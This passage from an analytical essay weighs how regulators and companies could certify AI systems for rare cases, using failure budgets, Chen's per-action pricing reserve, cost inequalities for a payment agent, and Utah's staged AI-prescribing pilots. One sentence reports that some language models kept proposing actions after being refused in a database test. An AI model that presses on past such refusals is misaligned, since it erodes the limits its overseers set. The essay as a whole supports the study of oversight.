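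In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reports. Manufacturers argue that their cars meet this standard in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. At a session in March, Japan's representative said the draft rules relied more on safety cases, company safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving products that Koopman helped write, also requires a safety case and sets no failure rate.

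A safety case can address a rare hazard that appears in no driving log. A carmaker might argue that a flooded underpass is dangerous, that the car detects standing water and turns back, and that simulations and track tests support both claims. But one weak step can undermine the whole argument. Boeing's argument for MCAS was also clearly structured, but it failed because pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

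Aviation regulators are still working out how to handle learned systems. Levy and Perl describe a working group that EUROCAE, a standards body, set up in coordination with the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, to find a way to certify neural networks. EASA's 2024 guidance covered learned systems that assist people or work with them, but not systems at EASA's highest level of automation.

None of these rules sets a failure rate for a single rare kind of situation. The American Heart Association's goals for defibrillators come closer, because they set a separate limit for each heart rhythm.

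### A failure budget and a price for each action

Under Levy and Perl's two-stage proposal, a public authority would set the failure rate that is missing for AI, along with the range of conditions, before the developer runs any tests. They compare this first stage to choosing a safety integrity level, which has to happen before design because it determines what evidence the developer will need.

Their example is a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. It has to cope with glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and the three share one failure budget:

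sum of (how often each condition occurs × failure rate in that condition) ≤ acceptable failure rate.

This guarantee holds only on average, so the failure rate in a rare condition can be very high. The worked example divides the budget into a limit for each condition, but that doesn't help unless the regulator also sets a ceiling on the failure rate that applies however rare the condition is.

Certifying a failure probability of one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 billion billion test cases under the test's inequality, even if the system never fails. The zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion. The certificate also does not cover conditions outside the range the authority chose, so it leaves out cases nobody has foreseen.

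*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes pricing actions one at a time, as an insurer would. A contract sorts an agent's actions into seven classes, such as reading data, destroying data and making commitments to outsiders. Each class has a safe default, such as drafting a large payment and waiting for a person to approve it. The price of an action is a cautious estimate of how much more it could lose than the default. The agent may act only if the price fits within a reserve, which shrinks as the agent acts.

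Suppose the company sets aside $200,000 a year and prices each redirection at $95,000. The agent could handle two letters alone, and the other eight would go to a person.

Chen tested the method in four settings, including customer refunds and airline bookings. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority varied by a factor of 22. In a live test on a database, the method prevented losses with all three language models when the reserve was low, although some models kept proposing actions for longer after a refusal.

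The difficulty in rare cases is setting the right price. Chen sets it with conformal prediction, for which thirty letters would again be too few. If the company calibrated on those letters alone, requiring coverage above 96.8% would make the price infinite unless something else limited the loss. The classes could also be misleading. Changing an account number seems reversible because the company can restore the old one, but a thief could collect many small payments in the meantime, since payments below a fixed cap have a price of zero under Chen's scheme. To prevent this, the price of the change would have to include everything that might follow from it.

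### The bound times the loss

Chen's comparison with a safe default points to a general rule. A system may act alone in a given kind of case if

upper bound on its failure rate × largest loss ≤ expected loss of the fallback + cost of the delay.

With thirty clean letters, the upper bound is 9.5%. The left side is then $19 per decision if the company can limit the loss from a wrong redirection to $200, and $95,000 if the loss can reach $1 million.

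Suppose that clerks fail on 1 letter in 100 and that waiting for them costs $500. If a failure can lose at most $200, the expected cost of using the clerks is $502, which is more than the agent could lose, so it should act alone. If a failure could lose $1 million, the expected cost of using the clerks is $10,500, and the agent should hand the letter over. To act alone, it would need evidence that its failure rate is at most 1.05%, which takes 284 letters without a failure, or about 28 years. If clerks fail on only 1 letter in 1,000, it would need 1,996 such letters.

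The two sides are equal when the largest loss is

cost of the delay / (agent's upper bound − fallback's failure rate),

which is $500/(9.5% − 1%), or about $5,900. The company can therefore decide what to do now, without waiting decades for more letters, if it can keep the loss below that amount.

The comparison deliberately favours the fallback by using the worst plausible failure rate for the agent and an expected rate for the clerks. If it used the worst plausible rate for both, the agent would appear better than any single clerk just because it had handled all thirty letters and each clerk only ten.

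If the agent really fails only once in 10,000 letters, this caution loses the company money every year, because handing letters over causes delays. But if the company trusts the agent too early, a single mistake could cost as much as $1 million, twice what ten delays a year at $500 each would cost over a hundred years.

### Five standards for the same letters

Regulators and companies could apply at least five standards to rare cases, each of which sets or limits a different part of the inequality. The table shows what each standard would require before the agent could redirect payments alone, if, without a cap, a mistake could cost $1 million.

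| Standard | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed failure rate for each kind of case | At most 1 failure in 1,000 | 2,995 clean letters |
| A rate that tightens with severity | An expected loss of at most $19 per decision | About 158,000 clean letters |
| No worse than the available alternative | Clerks who fail on 1 letter in 100, with a $500 delay | 284 clean letters |
| A cap on the worst loss | At most $5,900 can go to a new account before the supplier confirms it | The 30 clean letters on record |
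| No acting alone without direct evidence | Tests on both genuine and forged letters | Forgeries, which the log may not contain |

A fixed limit on the failure rate for each kind of case is easy to understand, and it means a good record on ordinary payments can't make up for a bad one on merger letters. But the total risk then depends on the number of kinds. If Concorde had been able to fail catastrophically in 10,000 ways instead of 100, a limit of one in a billion per hour for each would have allowed one catastrophe in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the regulators' target. A company could also hide a high failure rate in one kind of case by combining that kind with a larger one.

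A regulator could prevent this by publishing a list of kinds and also limiting the total. The total would need to include an allowance for kinds that are not on the list. For the agent with 10,000 rare kinds, the missing mass after a year was about 9 in 10,000 decisions, so the regulator could assume that the agent fails in all of those. This assumption is pessimistic, but it makes the company account for kinds it hasn't seen.

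A fixed rate also treats a $200 mistake like a $1 million one, which can be addressed by lowering the permitted rate as severity rises. In aviation, the permitted rate is 100 times lower for "hazardous" failures than for "major" ones, and 100 times lower again for "catastrophic" failures. Expected harm stays the same if each class is 100 times worse than the one before. For the payment agent, however, this standard requires the most evidence for the decisions where evidence is scarcest, and collecting 158,000 letters would take nearly 16,000 years. It also gives companies a reason to classify failures as less severe than they are, as Boeing did with MCAS.

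Aircraft manufacturers compensate for the shortage of evidence by combining several safeguards and arguing that they won't fail together. The payment company could similarly require a digital signature from the supplier as well as the agent's approval. Assessing severity without assuming a successful rescue guards against optimistic classification. Under the 2024 FAA guidance, manufacturers consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

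The UN's rule for driverless cars compares them with a competent driver, which avoids the question of whether a machine should have to meet a strict failure rate that the person it replaces doesn't. But this comparison is hardest to make in rare cases, where nobody knows how often people fail. The FAA sets precise limits for machines but does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew errors. For the merger letters, the agent needs seven times as much evidence if clerks fail on 1 letter in 1,000 than if they fail on 1 in 100, so a company eager to automate could choose the higher failure rate for its clerks.

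The comparison is still useful when the alternative is clearly bad, as in an untreated cardiac arrest, or clearly good, as when a clerk can settle the matter by phone the next day.

A cap on the worst loss is probably the most practical standard for rare cases, because it doesn't require the company to measure a small probability. Ordinary software can limit how much money goes to a new account, and engineers can test or even prove that the limit works. The company might send the first $5,900 to the new account and hold the rest until the supplier confirms receipt through a contact it registered earlier. The small payment then gives the company new evidence about the letter.

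The cap, however, leaves most of the delay in place, because a supplier owed $80,000 won't be satisfied with $5,900. The company therefore saves only part of the $500 that made acting alone worthwhile. A cap on each decision also doesn't limit the total, since two hundred forged letters could lead to $1.18 million in payments of $5,900 each. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total of all unconfirmed payments, which Chen's shrinking reserve could provide. Payments should also count as reversible only until a set deadline, because a bank may be unable to recover the money once the thief has moved it.

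Some harms can't be capped this way. One wrong decision by a car travelling at 60 miles per hour can kill someone, and no later correction will undo it. Lowering the speed reduces the possible harm, but that harm is still far worse than a short delay.

The last and strictest standard forbids a system to act alone in any kind of case for which there is no direct evidence. It follows from the inequality if we assume a failure rate of 100% when there is no evidence. With the same clerks and $500 delay, the agent could then act alone only if it could lose at most about $505.

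This standard could do harm if applied without exceptions. It would keep a driverless car from responding to anything new, although stopping in traffic can be dangerous too. If only real emergencies counted as evidence, the FAA could not have approved Autoland. The standard is more reasonable if staged tests count as direct evidence and it applies only where waiting is safe. Even then, the system has to recognise that a case is unfamiliar.

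### A hundred patients, then five hundred

Staged release lets a system earn its independence gradually. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
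2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the system referred to a person.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives slightly different details, with one physician in the first stage and daily reviews in the second. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

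If physicians found no errors in 500 cases, the overall error rate would be below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. This would be weak evidence about rare patients. A condition that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the 500. A condition that affects 1 in 100 would appear about five times, and five correct decisions rule out only error rates above 45%.

A system can also pass the pilot without a perfect record. With 95% agreement among the first 100 patients, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. The system could pass despite being wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 5% of the total, as long as none of them suffered serious harm.

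The pilot may still be reasonable, because it limits the harm a mistake can do. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and does not treat severe acne. Because of a weekly review, a physician should also notice an unsuitable cream within about a week. These limits protect patients better from a wrong drug than from a wrong diagnosis. If the system mistook a skin cancer for acne, the delay in treating the cancer would harm the patient even if the cream did not.

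Companies may also underestimate the largest loss when someone else would bear it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) addresses this by barring Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm that its system's outputs cause. The agreement lasts 12 months and does not mean the state has approved the technology.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, requires separate evidence for each drug class. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class before the system may renew that class alone, so success with a common class doesn't clear a rare one. If all 250 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate in that class is about 1.2%. The system must also refer complex encounters and those with conflicting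 information to a physician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce (2026). Rare patients within a class are still not counted separately. In the first five months, the system generally agreed with physicians, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the data came from the physicians themselves.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This problem is worst for rare cases. Suppose ten patients with an unusual condition reach Nolla's third stage, and the system treats them as ordinary. If none of them reports a side effect, a 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all ten.

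Reviewing every case forever would remove most of the benefit of automation, but reviewers can check rare cases more often than ordinary ones. The payment company could check a tenth of its ordinary payments and every merger letter, which would add only ten letters a year. It would also have to count each kind separately before loosening the review. At 4,000 changes of bank account a year, the agent would handle 500 in about six weeks, but only one or two of those would be merger letters, and it would take fifty years to handle 500 merger letters.
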